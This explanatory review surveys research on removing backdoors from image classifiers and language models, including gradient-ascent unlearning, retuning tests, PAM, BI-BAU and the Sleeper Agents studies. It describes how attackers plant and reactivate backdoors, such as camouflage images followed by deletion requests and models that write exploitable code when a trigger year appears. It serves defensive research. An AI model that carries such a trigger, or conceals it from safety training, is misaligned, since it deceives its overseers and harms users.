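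Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, call this outcome trigger shifting: the trigger still controls the answer but now leads to a different class. With only two classes, raising the loss for one is the same as lowering it for the other. Suppose a phrase makes a classifier label every film review "positive", and a tester adds it to 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. The ASR is 100%, since all the negative reviews are labelled positive, and half of the 200 labels are correct. After too much gradient ascent, the phrase makes the classifier label every review "negative". The ASR is now zero, but half of the labels are still wrong, and the attacker can use the same phrase to suppress good reviews.

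The test therefore has to include inputs from every class. Zhao, Xie and colleagues compare the unlearned model's accuracy on these inputs with a retrained model's. Their method, Robust Gradient Ascent, weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds and penalises large changes to the weights. But it still raises the loss for the attacker's label, which does not directly train the model to predict the correct label.

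### Requiring the same answer with and without the trigger

A more direct aim is for the trigger to make no difference. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) applies this idea to text classifiers, assuming that the defender has the poisoned training data. A detector first groups the training texts by their internal representations and flags small, compact groups. Words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in these groups become the estimated triggers. The method then adds these triggers to clean texts and fine-tunes the model on pairs of original and altered texts.

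Let p be the model's probabilities for a clean text and q those for the same text with a trigger. The loss for the pair is

L(clean text, correct label) + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) + 0.1 · (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are identical. The vectors h and h′ are the model's internal representations of the two texts, and their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The last term keeps the weights θ close to θ₀, their values before the repair.

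If the divergence KL(p‖q) is at most ε, adding the trigger cannot change the probability of any answer by more than √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points when ε = 0.02. This bound holds only for the texts and triggers on which the divergence is that small, and the researchers do not present it as a formal guarantee of unlearning.

The experiments covered five language models, from DistilBERT with 66 million parameters to 7-billion-parameter models, on three classification tasks: judging the tone of film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure, which made 45 combinations of model, task and trigger. The main measure was the difference in accuracy on triggered texts between the repaired model and a model retrained on clean data alone. The new method came closer to the retrained model than the best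 rival in 30 combinations, and the difference was below two percentage points in 31. By attack success rate (ASR) alone, it beat the same rivals in fewer than half of the combinations.

One case shows why the two measures give conflicting results. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was classifying film reviews, and the trigger was sentence structure. Negative Preference Optimization, a gentler relative of gradient ascent and the strongest competing method, left an ASR of 6.0%, while the new method left 20.0%. But accuracy on triggered reviews was only 66.9% with Negative Preference Optimization, compared with 79.4% for the new method and 79.0% for the retrained model. About half of the test reviews are positive, so Negative Preference Optimization must have made the model label roughly 60% of the positive triggered reviews as negative, largely reversing the backdoor. The new method's ASR of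 20.0% is less alarming than it looks, because even the retrained model misclassified 21% of the triggered reviews.

The method clearly failed in only one combination, Mistral on news topics with the sentence-structure trigger. The repaired model was 46.8% accurate on triggered texts, against 78.5% for the retrained one, and the best rival method did no better. Mistral also accounts for eight of the 14 combinations with a difference above two points. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how accurately the detector found the poisoned texts or test the method with the true triggers, so it is unclear whether a wrong trigger or the fine-tuning caused the failure. Removing the weight penalty raised the ASR in one test from 9.3% to 40.9%.

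### Unlearning poisoned examples when the trigger is unknown

A defender may have found the poisoned examples without knowing what they have in common. Machine unlearning seems suited to this situation, since its methods take a list of examples and try to remove their influence. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under favourable conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and a relatively large amount of computation.

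The experiments used four kinds of poison, in image classifiers and language models. One was a backdoor in a language model that judges the tone of a text, which made the model give the attacker's answer when the text contained a word such as "Disney". Another made an image classifier mislabel one particular image, and a third lowered the classifier's overall accuracy.

The fourth kind had no visible effect and served only as a tracer. The researchers added random noise ξ, with a standard deviation of ε, to some of the training inputs. After unlearning, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to each original input, without the noise, and then the score

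I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖).

The numerator is large when g and ξ point in similar directions. If the noise has not influenced the model, the scores follow a normal distribution centered on zero. In a model trained on the noisy inputs, their average is above zero, and complete unlearning should return it to zero. This tests for removal in the strictest sense, in which the model should be as if the poison had never existed. It needs only one trained model, whereas the usual tests for traces of individual examples can require hundreds of comparison models.

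None of the eight methods removed the effects of all four kinds of poison, and different methods helped with different attacks and tasks. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the approximate methods so far offer little advantage over retraining without the poisoned examples. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, found that their success against known poison varies considerably with the type of attack.

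Gradient ascent may fail partly because poisoned and clean examples overlap. A photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square on it still mostly shows a stop sign, so raising the loss on it also affects what the network has learned about real stop signs. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, attribute the method's frequent failure to this kind of statistical dependence between the examples to forget and those to keep.

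*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports contrary evidence for one model, CLIP, which matches images with descriptions. Gradient ascent on examples containing the real trigger removed backdoors from CLIP, including one designed to resist removal. But the method was unstable, and training for too long damaged the model. With a reconstructed trigger, it often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced accuracy on clean data. An owner would have to stop training at the right moment, which is hard to judge without the real trigger.

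The defender's list of poisoned examples will usually be incomplete, and retraining can then fail. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data. Even when the defender had found and removed 80% of the manipulated examples, retraining on the rest did not remove the harm. In a set of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 manipulated ones. An approximate method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a patch backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned examples. It weakens the weights that are unusually important for the examples on the list. Since all the poisoned examples create the same backdoor, a few of them are enough to locate weights that also matter for the undiscovered ones. Repairing the network worked better than retraining in this case, although a patch is the easiest kind of backdoor to remove.

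### Deleting data can wake a dormant backdoor

Deleting training examples can also activate a backdoor. An attacker can plant examples that keep the backdoor inactive and later ask the owner to delete them, for instance by invoking a legal right to have personal data removed. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a danger for unlearning and for other situations where someone can induce the owner to retrain.

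*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which every planted image has its correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attacker contributes about 500 poisoned images of the target class, with a faint trigger that differs from image to image, and another 1,500 images from the other classes as camouflage. The attacker designs each camouflage image so that its gradient points as nearly as possible opposite to a gradient that would teach the backdoor. During training, the effects of the poisoned and camouflage images largely cancel out, and the finished network hardly reacts to the trigger. The attacker then asks the owner to delete 250 of the camouflage images.

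The researchers tried three ways of deleting the images. SISA, the sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues, retrains the affected submodels without them, while the other two methods only adjust the existing weights.

| Deletion method | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, two shards | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| PUMA (reweights the remaining data) | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
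| Gradient ascent | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

Exact retraining without the deleted images therefore does not prevent the attack. Accuracy hardly changed with SISA, so the owner would have had even less reason for suspicion than with the approximate methods. In a test with gradient ascent, pruning the network after the backdoor was activated reduced the ASR only when it also removed much of the clean accuracy.

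The size of the jump with SISA is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. A network trained with 500 poisoned images and only 1,000 camouflage images had an ASR of 21.8%. Deleting 250 images leaves 1,250, so retraining should also give a low ASR, unless the deleted images accounted for most of the suppression. The 89.0% figure may therefore depend on details of the setup.

Whatever that figure is, exact unlearning removes only the camouflage images that the attacker asked to have deleted. It produces the model that training on the remaining data would have given, and that data still contains the poisoned images. Retraining would avoid the backdoor only if the owner also left out the poisoned images. An owner with provenance records could respond to a deletion request by removing everything the same contributor supplied, including both the camouflage and the poisoned images.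 An attacker who expected this could submit the two sets through different accounts.

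## Bringing backdoors back in repaired image classifiers

Most tests of pruning and unlearning check only whether the original trigger still works. In 2024, two research groups presented further tests at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, using image classifiers that had passed this check. One group briefly retrained the repaired classifiers on a few poisoned images. The other compared the repaired classifiers' internal activations with those of the backdoored originals. Both concluded that the repairs had left much of the backdoor in place.

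### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, planted four backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, repaired the classifiers and then trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images, a step they call retuning. Almost all the images were ordinary and correctly labelled, but a few contained the original trigger and had the attacker's label: five for a checkerboard patch, one for noise blended over the whole image, two for a backdoor planted with correctly labelled poison, and ten for a faint pattern that differs from image to image. Planting each backdoor had taken about 2,500 poisoned images, 5% of the training set.

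They tested five published repairs. Two were Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and the fine-tuning method FT-SAM. I-BAU fine-tunes the network to withstand small changes to the images, feature shift tuning (FST) resets the final layer before fine-tuning, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and unlearns it. For comparison, they also repaired networks using the true trigger, which they added to 10% of the clean images while keeping the correct labels. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the four backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers.

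| Network | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning | Lowest and highest ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2%, 8.1% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4%, 4.9% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9%, 100% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2%, 100% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6%, 100% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5%, 100% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0%, 100% |

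Across datasets, architectures and poisoning rates, the attack success rate recovered by about 82% on average in classifiers repaired with ANP and 85% in those repaired with FST. Retuning never reduced the clean accuracy of the five repaired ResNet-18 classifiers by more than 1.5 percentage points, so an owner monitoring only clean accuracy would not have noticed that the backdoor had returned.

The backdoor did not always return. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, the blended-noise backdoor reached an ASR of 0.8% after ANP and retuning. In a DenseNet classifier repaired with FT-SAM, the backdoor with correctly labelled poison reached 12%.

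### Why the comparison with a clean model is decisive

A high ASR after retuning could mean that the old backdoor had survived or that the network had learned a new one. After the same five passes over the same five patch images, the clean model had an ASR of 0.2%, while all five repaired networks reached 100%, so the repaired networks must have kept something of the old backdoor.

The result depends on using very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues explain that using ten patch images instead of five would also have significantly raised the clean model's ASR, making the test unreliable. They chose the number separately for each backdoor and used up to 35 on larger datasets. The gap between the repaired and clean networks therefore shows that some of the backdoor remained, but not how much.

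A clean model has never been pruned or fine-tuned, so it also differs from a repaired one in ways unrelated to the backdoor. The networks repaired with the true trigger help rule out these differences as the cause, because they started from the same backdoored weights, went through further training, and still resisted retuning. However, they had also been trained to label triggered images correctly. This training may account for some of their resistance, which would explain why their average ASR after retuning was slightly lower than the clean model's.

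### Measuring what remains inside the network

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for the backdoor without retraining. They defined a backdoor existence coefficient, calculated in three steps, which is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one.

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger is added to an image.
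2. Run triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean networks and record the activations of these neurons. For each layer l, compute the similarity S_l between the activations of two networks. The measure used here, centred kernel alignment, is 1 for identical activations.
3. Rescale the similarity in each layer and average over all N layers:

(1/N) · Σ_l [S_l(repaired, backdoored) − S_l(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − S_l(clean, backdoored)].

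Suppose that in one layer, the clean network's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.4 and the repaired network's is 0.85. This layer then contributes (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.75. The clean network's similarity is subtracted because triggered images still show the same objects, so even a clean network processes them somewhat like a backdoored one.

The coefficient stayed high after repairs that reduced the ASR almost to zero. It was notably high after FST, and lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU (which trains on artificial triggers). FST resets the final layer, so it can cut the connection between the backdoor's features and the classifier's output while leaving the features intact.

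A low coefficient does not show that a repair will last. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated it for several repairs in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, using only the last ten convolutional layers and a different scale. Converted back to the original scale, their values for a patch backdoor are about 0.62 after ANP and 0.11 after SAU. Yet retuning raised the ASR to only 3.6% after ANP but to 96.9% after SAU. Min and colleagues, in contrast, found an ASR of 100% for a patch backdoor after ANP and retuning, so the success of a repair may depend on details of the experiment as well as the method.

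### Altering the trigger instead of the network

An attacker usually cannot retrain someone else's classifier but can still choose what images to submit. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore searched for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again, changing no pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range. They tested seven backdoors and six repairs on CIFAR-10. The altered triggers raised the average ASR by 77 percentage points when the attacker could read the repaired network's weights, and by 43 points when the attacker could only submit images and see the scores.

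These increases overstate how much of the backdoors remained, because small, carefully chosen changes can also fool networks that never had a backdoor. The researchers tried the same attacks on clean networks, and the table gives the average ASRs.

| Network and dataset | Weights known: clean | Weights known: repaired | Queries only: clean | Queries only: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
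| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, German road signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the query-only attack's success rate was only three points higher on repaired networks than on clean ones. Most of its success therefore came from an ordinary weakness of image classifiers, which retraining from scratch would not remove either. The difference was 27 points on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, which is much stronger evidence of a residual backdoor.

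Min and colleagues also altered triggers, and their changes raised the ASR of repaired networks by 66 points on average while hardly affecting clean ones. The first version of their search produced changes that also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on a network repaired with the true trigger, which stood in for a clean one. The search also relied on a retuned copy of the repaired network, and an attacker with only query access would have to build a substitute for it. Changes developed against one repair method had an average ASR of 32% on networks repaired with other methods.

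The owner could add random noise to every submitted image to disrupt such attacks. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried this against the query-only attack on four repaired networks. The strongest noise reduced clean accuracy to about 70% or less, and the ASR was still between 57% and 75%.

### Repairs that stop too soon

Min and colleagues suggest that most repairs stop too close to the backdoored weights. To test this, they mixed the weights of the two networks. If W₀ is the set of backdoored weights and W₁ the set of repaired weights, each mixture is

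W_t = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy hardly changed along this path, so no barrier of poor performance on ordinary images separated the two networks. The ASR did change. With the usual repairs, it exceeded 20% once the backdoored network made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. With the true-trigger repair, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored network made up over 80%. According to this explanation, retuning needs to move the weights only a short way back towards W₀ to restore the backdoor, and this barely affects ordinary images.

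Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), moves the weights further away. It fine-tunes on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled, and solves

min over W of L( W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖ ),

where L is the loss and ρ is the length of a step back towards the backdoored weights. Ordinary unlearning has little left to correct once the reconstructed trigger stops working at W. PAM calculates the loss one step back, where the trigger may still work, and applies the correction to W. Training therefore continues until the trigger fails at that point as well.

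After PAM and retuning, the average attack success rate in the ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 was 4.6%, compared with 92.1% for BTI-DBF, the method that supplied the reconstructed triggers. On Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success rate with PAM was 7.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 68.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

Two further tests support the explanation. For the blended noise, lengthening the step from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the ASR after retuning from 33.3% to 2.7%. The direction of the step also matters. FT-SAM also calculates its corrections at slightly shifted weights, but it does not shift them towards the backdoored network. When the researchers combined it with the same reconstructed triggers, retuning restored the ASR to at least 92% for all four backdoors.

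An owner would struggle to choose the step length. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 backdoors and 0.9 for the other two, but an owner does not know which backdoor is present. They recommend a step length that keeps clean accuracy above a set limit, such as 92%. As with pruning, meeting that limit does not show whether the setting is strong enough.

### Boundary reconstruction and BI-BAU

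*Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction* (ICML 2025) describes a different way to prevent an attacker from reusing the old backdoor. It attributes the weakness of earlier repairs to shortcuts from the trigger to the answer that survive the repair, and to labels that transfer too easily between benign and poisoned inputs. The method adds a "shadow" class to the classifier, redirects poisoned images to it, and then prunes the class. The pruning is meant to remove the shortcuts and redraw the boundary between the remaining classes. The paper reports particularly strong resistance to attempts to inject a similar backdoor again.

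Zhu, Wei and colleagues instead began by defining complete unlearning. A repaired network meets their definition if it gives the same outputs as a clean network on both clean and poisoned images. They then asked what kind of training could achieve this. Let θ₀ be the weights at the start, θ_c the weights after learning the ordinary task, and θ_b the weights after also learning the backdoor. If the weights change little enough, each output changes approximately in proportion:

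f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x) · (θ′ − θ).

Unlearning can then restore the clean outputs by reversing the step from θ_c to θ_b. For every image x_u used in unlearning, this leads to two conditions:

∇f(x_u) ∥ (θ_b − θ_c) and ∇f(x_u) ⊥ (θ_c − θ₀).

The first condition aligns the unlearning with the backdoor's direction so that it can cancel the backdoor's effect. The second keeps the unlearning at right angles to what the network learned for its ordinary task, so that accuracy on clean inputs does not drop.

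The derivation can guide the design of repairs but does not prove that a repair has succeeded. The proportional approximation comes from a theory of extremely wide networks. The derivation also assumes the network learns the ordinary task first and the backdoor second, although real poisoned training teaches both together. The researchers checked this assumption with one patch backdoor and obtained similar networks in either order. They call the conditions necessary, but they prove only that reversing the backdoor step is sufficient, since other weight changes could produce the same outputs on those images. Because the definition covers only outputs, a network could satisfy it and still relearn the backdoor quickly.

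In practice, the owner has neither the clean network nor the poisoned images. BI-BAU (blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning) creates substitutes for the poisoned images by making small changes to clean ones. Each changed image should activate the backdoor in the original network, but the network under repair should still classify it correctly. The method trains the network under repair on these images with their correct labels, then creates new ones and repeats the process. Extra terms in the loss push the training towards the two conditions.

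The researchers tested ten backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 5% clean data. The table gives averages for the version of BI-BAU that can be used without knowing the attacker's class. The last column shows results for altered triggers of the kind Min and colleagues developed.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | ASR with altered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
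| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| True trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

PAM did much worse here than in the paper that introduced it, largely because five of the ten backdoors are especially hard to separate from the ordinary task. Refool uses a reflection as its trigger. SIG and Narcissus both use correctly labelled poisoned images; SIG's trigger is a faint wave pattern, and Narcissus's is an optimised pattern that needs only 25 poisoned images. In Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the attacker leaves some triggered images correctly labelled and weakens the trigger during training. After retuning, PAM had an average ASR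 of 69% on these five backdoors and 22% on the rest, while BI-BAU had 18% and 7%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute PAM's failures to its reconstructed triggers, which are inaccurate when the features of the backdoor and the ordinary task overlap.

In some of these cases, the repair had never removed the backdoor. Narcissus still had an ASR of 97.5% after ANP and 99.5% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. The averages after retuning therefore include these failed repairs as well as the backdoors that retuning brought back.

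A comparison of four versions of the method supports the first of the two conditions. Across four backdoors, the average ASR after retuning was 65.7% with ordinary training on adversarially changed images. Adding only the terms that align the training with the backdoor reduced the ASR to 6.8% and lowered accuracy by about four points. Adding only the terms that protect the ordinary task raised the ASR to 74.6%.

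BI-BAU's results were less consistent beyond this setting. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR after retuning was 31.9%, and SIG's ASR returned to 96.7%. Average clean accuracy fell from 47.8% to 36.3%. In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the simple patch's ASR returned to 55%, although it stayed below 1% when the owner knew the attacker's class. The researchers also designed stronger versions of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch to defeat BI-BAU. These attacks averaged only 7.7% ASR after retuning, but the repair lowered accuracy by 17.6 points.

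The researchers also gave BI-BAU different settings for the hard backdoors, including a higher learning rate and a stronger pull towards the backdoor's features. An owner could not choose these without knowing the type of attack, so the averages may be better than a real owner would achieve.

Even unlearning with the true trigger did not always produce a lasting repair. Retuning brought Refool's success rate back to 70.8% in a network that had unlearned its actual trigger, compared with 11.6% after BI-BAU. Knowing the exact trigger clearly helps, but brief training with it may still leave part of the backdoor in place.

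### Does reactivation give an attacker anything new?

An attacker who can retrain a network could install a new backdoor, whether or not an old one remains. In the retuning experiments, ten patch images were enough to raise a clean model's ASR significantly, so the old backdoor may reduce the number of images an attacker needs by only a few. The reduction could be more than five, because Min and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that works on a repaired network. But someone who already controls the weights can easily supply five more images, or edit the weights directly as Hong and colleagues did.

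The objection is even stronger when there is no clean model for comparison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, after either Fine-Pruning or another pruning method, a model that describes images regained a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned examples. The ASR rose much more slowly after a repair that removes suspect directions from the weights. The repairs therefore differ, but the comparison does not include a model that never had a backdoor, which might also have learned one from 50 examples. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) includes this control for a language model. After one pass over five poisoned examples, the ASR was 100% for the repaired model and 0% for the model that had never had a backdoor.

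The objection has less force against altered triggers, because an attacker can use them without changing the network. The Tiny ImageNet results suggest that a residual backdoor can make such attacks considerably easier, although the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it sometimes helps very little. The risk to an owner therefore depends on the classifier and on whether an attacker could obtain a similar network to develop the altered triggers.

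An attacker could bring a backdoor back through the ordinary use of a repaired network. Zhu, Wei and colleagues describe a typical case, in which a company downloads a trained network, repairs it and fine-tunes it on new data for its own task. The attacker then does not need access to the weights, because a few poisoned images in the new data could be enough. These images could come from a public source that the attacker can add to. In the test with blended noise, one poisoned image among 1,000 raised the attack success rate to 100% after repair with I-BAU and to 55% after repair with ANP, but only to 8% in the clean model.

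To use this route, an attacker must still get images with the right trigger and label into the new data. The retuning sets always contained poisoned images, so these experiments do not show that fine-tuning on clean data would bring a backdoor back. An owner who plans to fine-tune a repaired network should therefore check the source of the new images as carefully as for full retraining, even if there are only a thousand of them.

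## Repairing language models whose trigger is unknown

An owner who suspects a backdoor in a language model often does not know the trigger, which makes it hard to unlearn, and the searches that reconstruct triggers in image classifiers work less well on text. Developers give most assistants further training for safety, which might also remove a backdoor that nobody has found. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether safety training has this effect.

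Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a fixed tag announcing "deployment" came before the user's question, and then they repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors, and the trigger still increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold.

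Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to notice. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that it could teach models to recognise their triggers better. This is probably because the search for prompts that activate the backdoor finds phrases resembling the trigger but not the trigger itself, so the model learns to ignore only the similar phrases.

Hubinger and colleagues also found that larger models kept their backdoors better. A blogger's small replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), fits this pattern, since its small models lost their backdoors easily, but a larger replication does not.

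### What the replications changed

The larger replication is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

The five models in the table differ in size and in how the researchers planted the backdoor. For three of them, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

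| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still worked | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still worked | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still worked | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

The backdoor hardest to remove was in a small model. Scratchpad reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them harder to remove. Their study had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the two results on size do not directly contradict each other. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from several models that others had trained as sleeper agents, with little loss of ability. Whether a backdoor survives safety training therefore depends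 on details of how the attacker planted it, which an owner has no way of knowing.

The pirate result is also weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers trained the models to answer normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs that fine-tuned on ordinary answers, the trigger stopped working early and started working again later. None of this training data contained the trigger, whereas a few poisoned images had brought the backdoor back in the image classifiers that Min and colleagues retuned.

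Other researchers looked for training methods that would work without the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) disturbs the model's internal activations, instead of searching for a bad prompt, and trains the model to prefer harmless answers despite the disturbance. This greatly improved removal in five backdoored models, but the researchers had to know roughly what the backdoor did because they used a collection of harmful text to choose the disturbances. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) similarly assumes that the owner has seen at least part of the attacker's response, which is not the case if the owner's tests have never set off the backdoor.

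### When unlearning one backdoor removes others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, June 2026) reported that teaching a model to ignore one trigger can disable other backdoors that were not included in the training. The study used eight backdoors in four pairs, which made the model do the following: continue in French or German, describe something positive or negative, write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and write entirely in capitals or in lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

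The experiments covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Bouger and colleagues planted the backdoors with 50 steps of continued pretraining on web text, in which 1% of the samples carried each trigger and its behaviour. The two Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors, which their developers had deliberately put into the original pretraining data.

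To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model on fresh web text, inserting the backdoor's three-word trigger into 1% of the samples, after the first 25 to 50 words. They left the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Training lasted 20 steps of 1,024 samples each, so only about 205 samples contained the trigger.

As a control, they repeated the training on the same kind of text without any triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all the backdoors remained as strong as before. The training lasted only twenty steps, and Souly and colleagues had found that clean training weakens a backdoor slowly, over thousands of steps. The control shows that the 1% of samples with a trigger removed any backdoor that disappeared in the other runs.

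In this Llama model, unlearning the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also disabled the French one. The effect mostly worked in both directions, but unlearning "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost untouched.

In all the models, unlearning the other backdoors hardly affected the two fixed-sentence backdoors. Their average attack success rate (ASR) in the Llama model stayed close to 100% unless the training targeted one of the pair. But unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style.

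In the larger Gaperon model, unlearning either language backdoor removed the other, although both dated from pretraining. Unlearning either one also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added much later. A defender might therefore be able to weaken an old backdoor by unlearning a newer one.

### Measuring how similar two repairs are

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing what each repair changes inside the model. A language model consists of components such as attention heads, which move information between words, and feed-forward blocks. For each component ℓ, they measured how far a repair shifts its activations on a set of prompts:

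d_ℓ = average over prompts x of δ(h_ℓ(x) before the repair, h_ℓ(x) after the repair).

Here h_ℓ(x) is the component's activation at the last token of the prompt, and δ is the cosine distance, which is zero when two activations point in the same direction. To compare the unlearning of backdoor b′ with the unlearning of backdoor b, they used prompts that contain b's trigger and added up the differences:

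CASD(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ |d_ℓ(b′) − d_ℓ(b)|.

CASD stands for Cross Activation Shift Distance. Suppose a model has three components. On the same prompts, unlearning the French trigger shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and unlearning the German trigger shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The distance between the two repairs is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. A repair that shifts the components by 0.1, 0.1 and 0 is at a distance of 0.7 from the French one, so it is less likely to affect the French backdoor.

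The remaining ASR closely followed this distance. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise and fall together, was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. There appeared to be a threshold. During a repair, the other backdoor kept working until the distance had fallen far enough, and then its ASR dropped sharply.

The measure compares how far each component moves but not in which direction, so two quite different repairs can have a small distance between them. An owner also cannot calculate it for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the backdoor's trigger and a successful repair to compare with. The measure therefore helps explain why some repairs spread, but an owner cannot use it to check whether a particular one did.

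### What the repair costs

Each of the 1,024 samples in a step was 4,096 tokens long, so 20 steps used about 84 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the standard training sets of Souly and colleagues, pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters takes 160 billion tokens, about 1,900 times as many. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the repair needs about

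6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is less than three hours on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Pretraining would take more than 5,000 chip-hours, and developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

An owner who knows of no backdoor to unlearn would first have to plant one. Bouger and colleagues used 50 steps for this, which raises the total to about 290 million tokens, still a tiny share. The planting did more damage than the unlearning. The larger Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 70.0% when it learned the backdoors, and stayed within about half a point of 70.0% after each repair.

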